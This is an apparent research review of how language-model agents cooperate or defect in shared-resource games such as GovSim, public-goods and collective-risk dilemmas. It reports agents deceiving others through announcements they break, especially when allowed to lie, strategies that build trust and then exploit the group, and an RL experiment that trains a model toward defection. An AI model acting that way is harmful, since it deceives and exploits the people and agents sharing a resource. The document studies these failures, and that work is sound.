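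Rehm turned on extended reasoning for the same eight models in the fishery that can't feed all five agents. More groups avoided starvation, and the measure of overfishing fell from 57.7 to 35.0. The models and the game were unchanged, so this is a direct test of the effect of reasoning. But all eleven successful runs had reduced the number of members, and inequality between agents roughly doubled. Reasoning helped these groups survive partly by making them readier to expel someone, and some of the drop in overfishing may simply reflect fewer fishers.

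### Defection without reasoning

Reasoning can't fully explain free-riding, because some recent non-reasoning models defect too. Tewolde and colleagues found this in one-off dilemmas, though their prompt told agents to maximise their own points. GPT-4o free-rode in about 80 percent of their public-goods games but contributed in 96 percent of Li and Shirado's trials, which stated no goal. The instruction to maximise points may have contributed to this difference, but the studies also used different prompts and payoffs, and Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-4o reason before answering.

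When the games were repeated, switching reasoning on made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash's results. Across all four dilemmas, the model earned 63 percent of the gain from full cooperation when reasoning was on and 65 percent when it was off.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Turning on thinking mode barely changed how often two of the models cooperated. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without it and 26.5 percent with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rates with and without it differed by half a percentage point. The agents knew the number of rounds, so backward induction implies defecting from the start in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If reasoning mainly made models follow incentives, it should therefore have lowered cooperation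 more.

Reasoning may still have an effect despite these small differences. Affonso's non-reasoning models also wrote some text while deciding, and in Li and Shirado's test most of the fall in cooperation had happened after five or six steps. Writing a short explanation may matter more than making it longer.

The developer mattered far more than the thinking mode. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of this gap is due to their opponents, because GPT-5 Nano also played against other models while Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 percent of the time even after its opponent had cooperated, so more cooperative opponents wouldn't have closed the gap.

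In the final round, when nobody can retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, then stopped completely. Gemini's choices look like a calculation about the future. Claude's look more like either a settled preference or a failure to apply the textbook argument for defecting, and Affonso can't tell which.

An effect of reasoning measured with a single prompt might not hold with a different one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a non-reasoning model, cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's study. In Affonso's cooperation games, its cooperation rate never exceeded 18.5 percent in any round, including the first. Li and Shirado's prompt describes the cooperative option as giving points to a partner, whereas Affonso's labels the options with neutral letters and lists the payoffs. The studies weren't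 designed to be compared, and they also differed in payoffs and number of rounds, so the wording isn't certain to be the cause. Still, the change in set-up altered this model's cooperation rate about as much as switching from a non-reasoning model to a reasoning one did in Li and Shirado's study.

### How training could teach defection

Training is a likely cause, because the differences between developers are so large. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning models may tend to compete because some of the techniques behind them come from work on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that recent non-reasoning models defect because developers now train all models on written-out reasoning. No one has tested either explanation directly.

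*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) tests one way training could produce defection. The experimenters trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts, each describing a choice between cooperating with and defecting against another copy of Kimi that reads the same text. In one, two boats share a small lake for a single season, and each captain either limits the catch or trawls everything. Each captain earns 1 point if both limit their catch and nothing if both trawl. If only one trawls, that captain gains 2 points and the other loses 1.

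They trained the model with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the program collected 16 answers and scored each by the average points it would earn against the other 15. It then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer is paired with 11 others that cooperate and 4 that defect, and averages about 0.47 points. Each defecting answer is paired with 12 that cooperate and 3 that defect, and averages 1.6 points. The group's average is 0.75, so the training makes defection more likely. The same happens with any other mixture. If all 16 cooperated, each would score 1, and if all defected, each would score 0. But the program compares answers only within a group, so it keeps rewarding defection until every answer defects and scores 0.

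In one sample of Kimi's reasoning, from a version about two market stalls, Kimi at first noted that defecting was better whatever the other seller did. It then argued at length that the other seller, as its copy, would reach the same conclusion, and it cooperated. After 70 training steps, it still noticed that the other seller was a copy, but decided that this made no difference and defected. It reasoned at length both times, but the training had rewarded defecting.

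The training also changed Kimi's answers to philosophical questions. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act whose own effects are best. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so the agent should defect. Under evidential decision theory, the agent also considers what its choice indicates about the world, including what a copy is probably doing, and so should cooperate. After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call the causal theory correct. On a 130-question test, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal one, and 2 changed the other way.

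The experimenters chose this set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that developers train their products directly on such games. They expect the pressure to be weaker and noisier in more general training with several agents. Much reasoning training uses mathematics and programming problems, which have no opponent to exploit, so it need not teach defection in this way. But together with Liu and colleagues' work on Mistral-7B, the experiment shows that training can push a model's reasoning towards either cooperation or defection.

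### Asking "what if everyone did this?" among copies

"What if everyone did this?" is close to a literal question for a language model that shares a fishery with copies of itself. Five copies with the same instructions will tend to make the same choice, so if one decides to take 20 tons, the others probably will too. For a human fisher, the question describes an imaginary case, because the other fishers make up their own minds.

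Yuan and colleagues show how similarly two copies of one model can behave. The copies had to collect coloured balls, which worked only if they picked different ones. When the program always chose the model's most probable output, no pair ever finished. Both copies chose the same ball, and after each collision both changed their choice in the same way. Calling one the leader and the other the follower didn't help.

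A short calculation shows how much similarity it takes to change the best choice. In Li and Shirado's game, contributing costs a player 50 points, and every other player's contribution brings it 50. Suppose a player's decision to contribute makes it more probable, by an amount *r*, that each of the other three has also decided to contribute. An evidential reasoner then expects to gain

3 × 50 × *r* − 50,

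which is positive when *r* is greater than one third. For perfect copies *r* is 1, and contributing looks 100 points better. One third is also how much weight a *homo moralis* player, who cares partly about what would happen if everyone acted alike, must put on that question before it contributes in this game. A selfish agent among sufficiently similar copies can therefore reach the same decision as a moral one.

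A causal decision theorist would object that the resemblance is irrelevant, because the other copies' choices don't depend on this one and keeping the points yields 50 more whatever they choose. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades, so following the causal theory isn't enough to show that a model's reasoning is defective.

The argument also applies only if an agent knows that it is among copies. Kimi's prompts state this. GovSim's agents read about four fishers with names such as Kate and Jack, and Li and Shirado's prompt mentions only "three other participants". The success of the universalisation prompt in GovSim is therefore no evidence that agents reasoned about copies. The argument also weakens as copies build up different histories and become less alike, and it weakens further when an agent deals with other companies' models.

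### An experiment that would decide the matter

To find out whether reasoning itself lowers cooperation, an experimenter could have one model play both the lake and the pool games, with its reasoning switched on and off. Each game would have a one-round version and a version with a 99 percent chance of another round after each one. In a one-round lake game, an agent that wants fish should ask for all of them, so self-interest would favor the same behavior in both games at each length. Every prompt would give the agent the same goal of maximizing its own total earnings.

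The other players should be simple programs that cooperate until somebody defects, and the agent should know this. The agent then doesn't have to guess what the others will do, and it has no past defections to react to unless it caused them. The three explanations would predict different results when the experimenter switches reasoning on.

| If reasoning... | One-round lake and pool | Repeated lake and pool |
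|---|---|---|
| makes the model follow incentives | Less cooperation | More cooperation |
| lowers cooperation in itself | Less cooperation | Less cooperation |
| brings out the textbook answer for a familiar game | Less in the pool, little change in the lake | Less in the pool, more in the lake |

The experimenter would need a model that doesn't already cooperate or defect every time, or there would be no room for change. They would also need to test several wordings, because Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved so differently in two studies.

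Switching reasoning on and off would not show how reasoning training changes a model, because the effects of that training may remain when the model answers immediately. To test for them, a developer could train two copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, rewarding one for correct answers after long reasoning and the other for correct immediate answers. Neither copy would see a game during training. If only the copy trained to reason then kept its points rather than contributing them to the shared pool in the repeated game, reasoning training would be the cause, even though it never rewarded selfishness.

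## Whether cooperation survives selfish members, larger groups and changed conditions

A model that cooperates with copies of itself may do worse when one member of the group is selfish or less able. Deployed agents will often work in such mixed groups, because their owners choose different models and give them different instructions. These groups may also be far larger than GovSim's five agents, and the resource they share may recover less reliably than GovSim's fish.

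### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of a selfish newcomer using GPT-4o, their most successful model. Four agents shared a resource for three months, which gave them time to agree on a limit. A fifth agent joined in month four. The researchers prompted it to maximise its own profit without caring how the others fared, and gave it no information about what the others had agreed.

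| | Ordinary group of five | With greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average survival time | 9.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Average gain per agent | 66.0 units | 34.8 units |
| Equality | 94.4% | 71.7% |
| Overuse | 10.8% | 15.7% |

The survival rate fell by three runs out of 15, which could be chance, but the average gain nearly halved. Piatti and colleagues also print a successful run, in which the newcomer took a lot in its first month, talked with the others, and took less from then on. Even a purely selfish agent had reason to take less.

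The newcomer's late start explains little of the fall in equality. If every agent took 10 tons in each month it was present, the newcomer would finish with 90 tons and the others with 120, and equality would still be about 96 percent.

Even a fair-minded newcomer would cause trouble, though. Four fishers can each take 12 tons from a full lake and the fish will grow back. If a fifth does the same, the group catches 60 tons and the fish stock shrinks. The original four therefore have to lower their own limit as well as restrain the newcomer. The comparison with an ordinary group of five can't separate the effect of greed from the effect of having to renegotiate.

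### Why the first harvest decides so much

Curvo and colleagues varied the models within a group rather than the agents' motives. Groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini agents empty the lake in the first month, while groups of only DeepSeek-V3 agents keep it healthy all year. Each combination apparently had three runs.

| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 12 |
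| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 3.7 |

Conversation changed GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. It overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the DeepSeek-V3 agents proposed a limit. But GovSim's agents harvest before they talk, so the damage from overfishing may be hard to undo by the time they discuss it.

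Suppose each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons in the first month and every other agent takes 10. With one GPT-4o-mini agent in the group, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons. With two it starts with 60, with three 40, and with four only 20. (The groups with three did even worse than this, since they lost the lake at the first harvest, so somebody must have taken more than 20.)

The obvious limit to propose is 10 tons each, but that is too high for a depleted lake. If the lake holds 80 tons and all five agents take 10, the remaining 30 grow to 60. A second harvest at the same limit leaves 10, which grow to 20, and the third harvest takes those. If the lake starts at 60 tons, the second harvest empties it. To save the lake, the agents have to take well under 10 tons each for a while, and Curvo and colleagues report that the DeepSeek-V3 agents underfished when they needed to.

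The GPT-4-turbo groups may have made this mistake. They lasted 3.7 months on average, about as long as a group would last by sticking to 10 tons, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this. GPT-4-turbo had a perfect record when it played only with its own copies, but it never had to restore a depleted lake in those runs, so the record is poor evidence that it can recover from another player's error.

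An obvious test would be to let the agents talk before the first harvest. Talking might not stop an agent determined to cheat, but GPT-4o-mini seems to have needed only to be told the right amount to harvest.

### Secret overfishing and broken announcements

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) classifies uncooperative strategies, including greedy exploitation, deception, threats and punishment, and simulates them as multi-turn plans. An agent might cooperate at first to build trust, then gradually take more while still sounding cooperative. In three simulated environments, such behaviour could quickly destabilise a group.

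A little overfishing by one agent can empty the lake in GovSim. If four fishers keep taking 10 tons and the fifth takes 15, the stock falls from 100 tons to 90, then 70, then 30, and the fourth harvest empties it. In the standard game the others would notice, because a moderator announces every catch, but agents that share an online service usually can't see how much of it the others use.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, looked for unprompted deception. Twenty GPT-5 mini agents build up industry and weapons, which can deplete a shared biosphere, and may attack their neighbours to steal industry. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. The experimenters falsely tell the agents that green industry can restore the biosphere. In some versions, each agent announces whether it will attack next turn and whom, and the experimenters compare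 the announcement with what the agent does.

Agents' announcements did not match their actions 44 percent of the time, or 65 percent when the prompt gave permission to lie. Most mismatches were threats that the agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different target. In no more than about 2 percent of announcements did an agent promise peace and then attack.

Some of this may not be lying, because an agent can announce its plan honestly and change its mind a turn later when it sees its neighbours' new strength. The 44 percent is therefore an upper limit on deliberate deception. The increase to 65 percent is better evidence of deception, since only the permission changed.

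Surprisingly, the extra dishonesty did not harm the biosphere. When agents had no record of who had been truthful, groups allowed to lie ended with 46 percent of the biosphere left, compared with 40 percent for groups not allowed to lie. Showing agents their neighbours' record of truthfulness raised these figures to 61 and 54 percent. But the agents' announcements were about attacks. Lying about how much they take from the common stock would probably do more harm, and this game doesn't test that.

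Bhandary and colleagues also tried telling agents how much of the biosphere remained. When it was plentiful, agents given this information used more of it, and the share left at the end fell from 73 to 57 percent. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which describes the information as reducing depletion. At the lower starting level, every run ended in extinction with or without the information.

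### Groups of up to 256

Willis and colleagues could study much larger groups because their models write a strategy once and a program then plays it. They asked six models for strategies with a "collective" or "exploitative" attitude and left each model to interpret the word. Each model produced up to 512 strategies per attitude for each game. Groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256 strategies from the same model then played 20 rounds, in which the only options were to cooperate or defect.

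One of the three games is a public-goods game that doubles contributions. In the second, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. The third is a shared resource that starts with 4 units per player. A cooperator takes half of an equal share of the stock, and a defector takes a full share. If everyone cooperates, the remaining half grows back completely, so each player collects 2 units a round, or 40 in total. If everyone defects in the first round, each player gets 4 units and nothing after that.

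Larger groups generally did worse with the shared resource, and the rules may explain why. One defector lowers the next round's stock by 16 percent in a group of four but by less than 1 percent in a group of 64, so each player in the larger group has much less reason to hold back for the sake of its own later harvests. In the public-goods game, the multiplier stays at 2 whatever the group's size, so the return per token also falls, from a half with four players to one thirty-second with 64. Because size and incentive change together in these games, differences between groups can't be attributed to size alone.

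In the game that needs half the group to contribute, GPT-5 Mini did terribly in groups of 16 or more, partly for a reason unrelated to incentives. Some of its strategies assumed a rota, such as even-numbered players contributing in even rounds. The prompt ruled out such schedules, and the other strategies were not written to follow them. When the others failed to keep to the rota, these strategies defected to punish them.

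Willis and colleagues conclude in their abstract that newer models tend to produce worse results than older ones when agents put individual gain first. Their results for the shared resource give this some support. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible result unless most agents had the collective instruction, while the older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better.

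Mistral 7B wrote nearly the same strategies whichever attitude the prompt asked for. A model that can't follow an instruction to exploit others will look harmless when given one. The more capable models also differed from one another. In the public-goods game, groups of DeepSeek R1 strategies did well even when all of them were supposed to be exploitative, whereas Claude's exploitative strategies defected throughout.

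### When users copy the best earners

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude. The users start evenly spread over the twelve combinations, and their agents play in groups of 4 or 64. After each generation, the 64 most successful users keep their strategies. The rest copy other users, favouring those who earned more, and one in ten of them then changes at random. Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each game and group size. The table shows which combination was most common at the end, and how much of the possible gain from cooperation the population achieved.

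| Game | Groups of 4 | Gain achieved | Groups of 64 | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Claude, exploitative (100 of 100) | 20% | Claude, exploitative (100) | 12% |
| Half must contribute | Claude and GPT-5 Mini, exploitative (50 each) | 52% | Claude, exploitative (100) | 20% |
| Shared resource | Gemini, collective (91) | 73% | Claude, exploitative (98) | 5% |

Group size can matter a great deal when agents share a resource. At the start, half the users choose the collective attitude, so about one in sixteen four-member groups consists entirely of collective agents. Those groups sustain the resource and earn far more than the rest, and other users copy them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of collective agents, so users in groups of that size don't get this advantage.

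In groups of four, no combination ever reached 75 percent of the population, and the winner was only the most common one after 200 generations. The simulation also assumes that users can see what everyone earns and switch freely, with no brand loyalty or switching costs. Willis and colleagues accept that these assumptions make the result an indication of risk more than a forecast. It is still worrying, because no user in the simulation wants a bad result for the group.

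### Agents that only want to keep the lights on

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, four copies of one model each manage an electricity supply. The prompt instructs each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run, rather than to beat the others. Each needs 10 kWh a night and has 7.25 kWh of surplus by day, so together they are short by 11 kWh a round. They can draw on a shared reserve, contribute to it, or switch off some of their own demand. The prompt includes a note that drawing heavily on the reserve can reduce later capacity for everyone, but no instruction to protect it. The agents can't talk to each other.

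The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and renews fastest when half full. The experimenters changed only the speed of renewal. The table shows how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over 24 rounds. A score of 0 means it never fell below half full, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Model | Maximum renewal 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
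| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

The good results on the left required no sacrifice, because renewal could cover the whole shortfall. Once renewal was too slow to do so, all three models ran the reserve down. With the slowest renewal, 29 of the 30 runs effectively emptied it.

At a nightly demand of 9.17 kWh per agent, the agents together needed 1.83 kWh more each round than the reserve could replace, or less than half a kilowatt-hour each. They could roughly have closed this gap if each had switched off about 5 percent of its demand. Instead, they protected their supply early on and lost far more of it later.

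Selfishness alone doesn't explain why the models drained the reserve. The experimenters calculated that self-interested users would preserve it if they gave each round 95 percent of the weight of the one before, but at 90 percent would drain it about as badly as the models did. The models behaved like impatient users, but poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve renews or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behavior.

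Of the three models, only Gemini benefited from more reasoning. At high reasoning effort, its score improved from 0.46 to 0.10 (lower is better), while the scores of GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 hardly changed or got slightly worse. Each setting had ten runs, so the Gemini result is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Friends, enemies and neutral parties

GovSim's prompts normally include nothing about how agents feel towards one another. Shen and colleagues added such statements and found that hostility did great damage to some groups of GPT-4.1 agents. They also tested three other models, and varied three kinds of relationship: how favourably agents regard each other, how far they believe each other, and how readily they act on each other's proposals. They ran each setting five times. In groups of three, fully positive relationships gave clearly better results than fully negative ones in 10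 of the 12 combinations of model and relationship. Both exceptions involved Qwen-3-32B, for which the direction of the effect was uncertain.

Surprisingly, groups did worse in 11 of the 12 combinations when agents were told that their relationships were neutral than when they were told nothing about them. Perhaps the agents treat fellow fishers as friendly by default, and the word "neutral" overrides that default. Or perhaps any mention of relationships distracts them from managing the fish.

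The effect also depends on which pairs of agents the prompt mentions. In groups of five Llama-3.3-70B agents, telling them to be receptive to one another's proposals raised the combined sustainability score by 41 points when the stated ties formed a chain, but by only 0.3 when they formed a tree. In both cases, every agent could talk to all the others. Because the effect varies this much, a designer can't assume that a friendly team description in a prompt will help.

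### Paying a fair share whatever the risk

Agents may also cooperate without a good reason to. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games of a collective-risk dilemma. Six players each start with 40 units and give 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends below its target of 120 units, everyone loses all their remaining units with probability *p*.

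If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the risk of losing everything. Paying is therefore better for the group only when the risk is above one half. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half the games when the risk was 90 percent and in none when it was 10 percent.

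Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also gave when the risk was zero, even though a contribution then costs the giver money and helps nobody. When asked separately, three could usually work out which plan paid more at a given risk, but they kept contributing the same amount. Similarly, Llama-3-70B in GovSim could find the safe harvest in a test but still used up the grass.

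Huynh and colleagues' standard prompt says that the group "must" reach the target and calls the loss a "disaster", so they tested whether this wording was responsible. They replaced such phrases with plain ones, then added a statement that only the agent's own final payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions out of 40.

| Model | No risk, standard prompt | No risk, plain wording | No risk, own payoff stated | 10% risk, own payoff stated | 90% risk, own payoff stated |
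|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Moral wording made little difference, but a clear goal stopped most of the pointless giving. Even with that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving its full share at high risk. The results at zero risk are more informative, because a very cautious player might also give 20 units to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing everything.

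The models adjusted to the other players, though often badly. Each model played with five simple programs. When the programs never gave anything, the target was out of reach, and a model that had given 2 units in each of the first six rounds could then be certain of this from the record alone. Once the record made it certain, Claude and Gemini almost entirely stopped giving, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each gave another 11 or 12 units.

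When each member of a group contributes exactly its fair share, the group falls short if one member gives less. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude agents, which tended to contribute slightly more than they needed to, could still reach the target with a Qwen agent as a member.

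Larger groups helped selfish agents in Willis and colleagues' simulations of copying, but these results suggest that a larger population can help cooperative agents if group size stays the same. Within any one group, the player who gives least earns most, so copying favours Qwen when the whole population is a single group of six. At 90 percent risk, the resulting groups reach the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent if models are chosen at random. But in a population of 30 that keeps forming new groups of six, copying favours Gemini when the risk is 50 or 90 percent. An agent that causes its group to miss the target still earns more than the group's other members, but less than agents in groups that succeed.

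### Moral prompts in mixed company

The universalisation prompt was not used in the greedy-newcomer test or with Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups, and the energy study included no moral prompt. These experiments therefore don't show whether the prompt would restrain a selfish member or protect the others from one.

There is reason to doubt that it would protect them. Suppose four fishers follow the number in the prompt exactly and the fifth always takes 20 tons. The program lowers the number as the lake shrinks, so the four take 10 tons each in the first month, then 8, then 5, then 3. The lake is empty after the fourth harvest, when the four have caught 26 tons each and the fifth has caught 80. The fifth would have caught more over a full year at 10 tons a month, but an owner who compares agents within one group would see only that it caught more than the others.

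Willis and colleagues came closest to testing this when they mixed exploitative agents with agents given a one-word instruction to be collective. In the public-goods game, Gemini and GPT-5 Mini groups needed a majority of collective agents before they did better than groups with none. Willis and colleagues suggest that developers could build a bias towards the collective into their models, through training or a default prompt, much as they already build in safety measures. If most developers did this, it would reach far more agents than a prompt that each owner can delete.

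### From games to deployed agents

In ordinary work, an agent usually strains a shared service only as a side effect of another task, such as writing a report or booking a flight. GovSim's prompt, by contrast, is entirely about the shared resource. The energy study is closer to ordinary work because its agents are trying to keep their own supply running, but its prompt still explains how heavy use harms the reserve. An agent that never reads such an explanation is less likely to show restraint.

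In most of these experiments, the agents are also told how the resource or the payoffs work, which users of an online service seldom know. Bhandary and colleagues' agents, the exception, had a false account of how their resource worked.

Using identical copies could bias results in either direction. Copies can settle on the same safe limit without discussion, which makes cooperation look easier than it would be among strangers. They can also all make the same mistake and catch all the fish in the first month, whereas a more varied group might have left some.

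Models have probably also read a great deal about overfished lakes and free-riders. Willis and colleagues name the game in their prompt, and Huynh and colleagues name it in their standard prompt. An agent may then repeat what it has learned about such games, whether that is to contribute a fair share or to defect. An error message from an overloaded server would not remind it of that lesson.

The percentages are less reliable than the mechanisms behind them. Three runs are enough to show that GPT-4o-mini can ruin a lake for four better fishers, but too few to estimate how often it would. Many of the recent experiments also use small, cheap models. Companies that run thousands of agents at once have good reason to choose such models, so this is less of a weakness than it sounds, but it leaves the strongest models of late 2026 largely untested in mixed groups.

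A lake is the right comparison for only some resources. In a fishery, damage from one month carries into the next, which is why a bad first harvest is so hard to repair. A service that limits its traffic may recover within minutes once the requests stop, so an early mistake does little harm and agents can learn from it. A shared budget doesn't grow back at all. GovSim's results are most relevant to resources that recover slowly from overuse, such as a battery that heavy use wears out.
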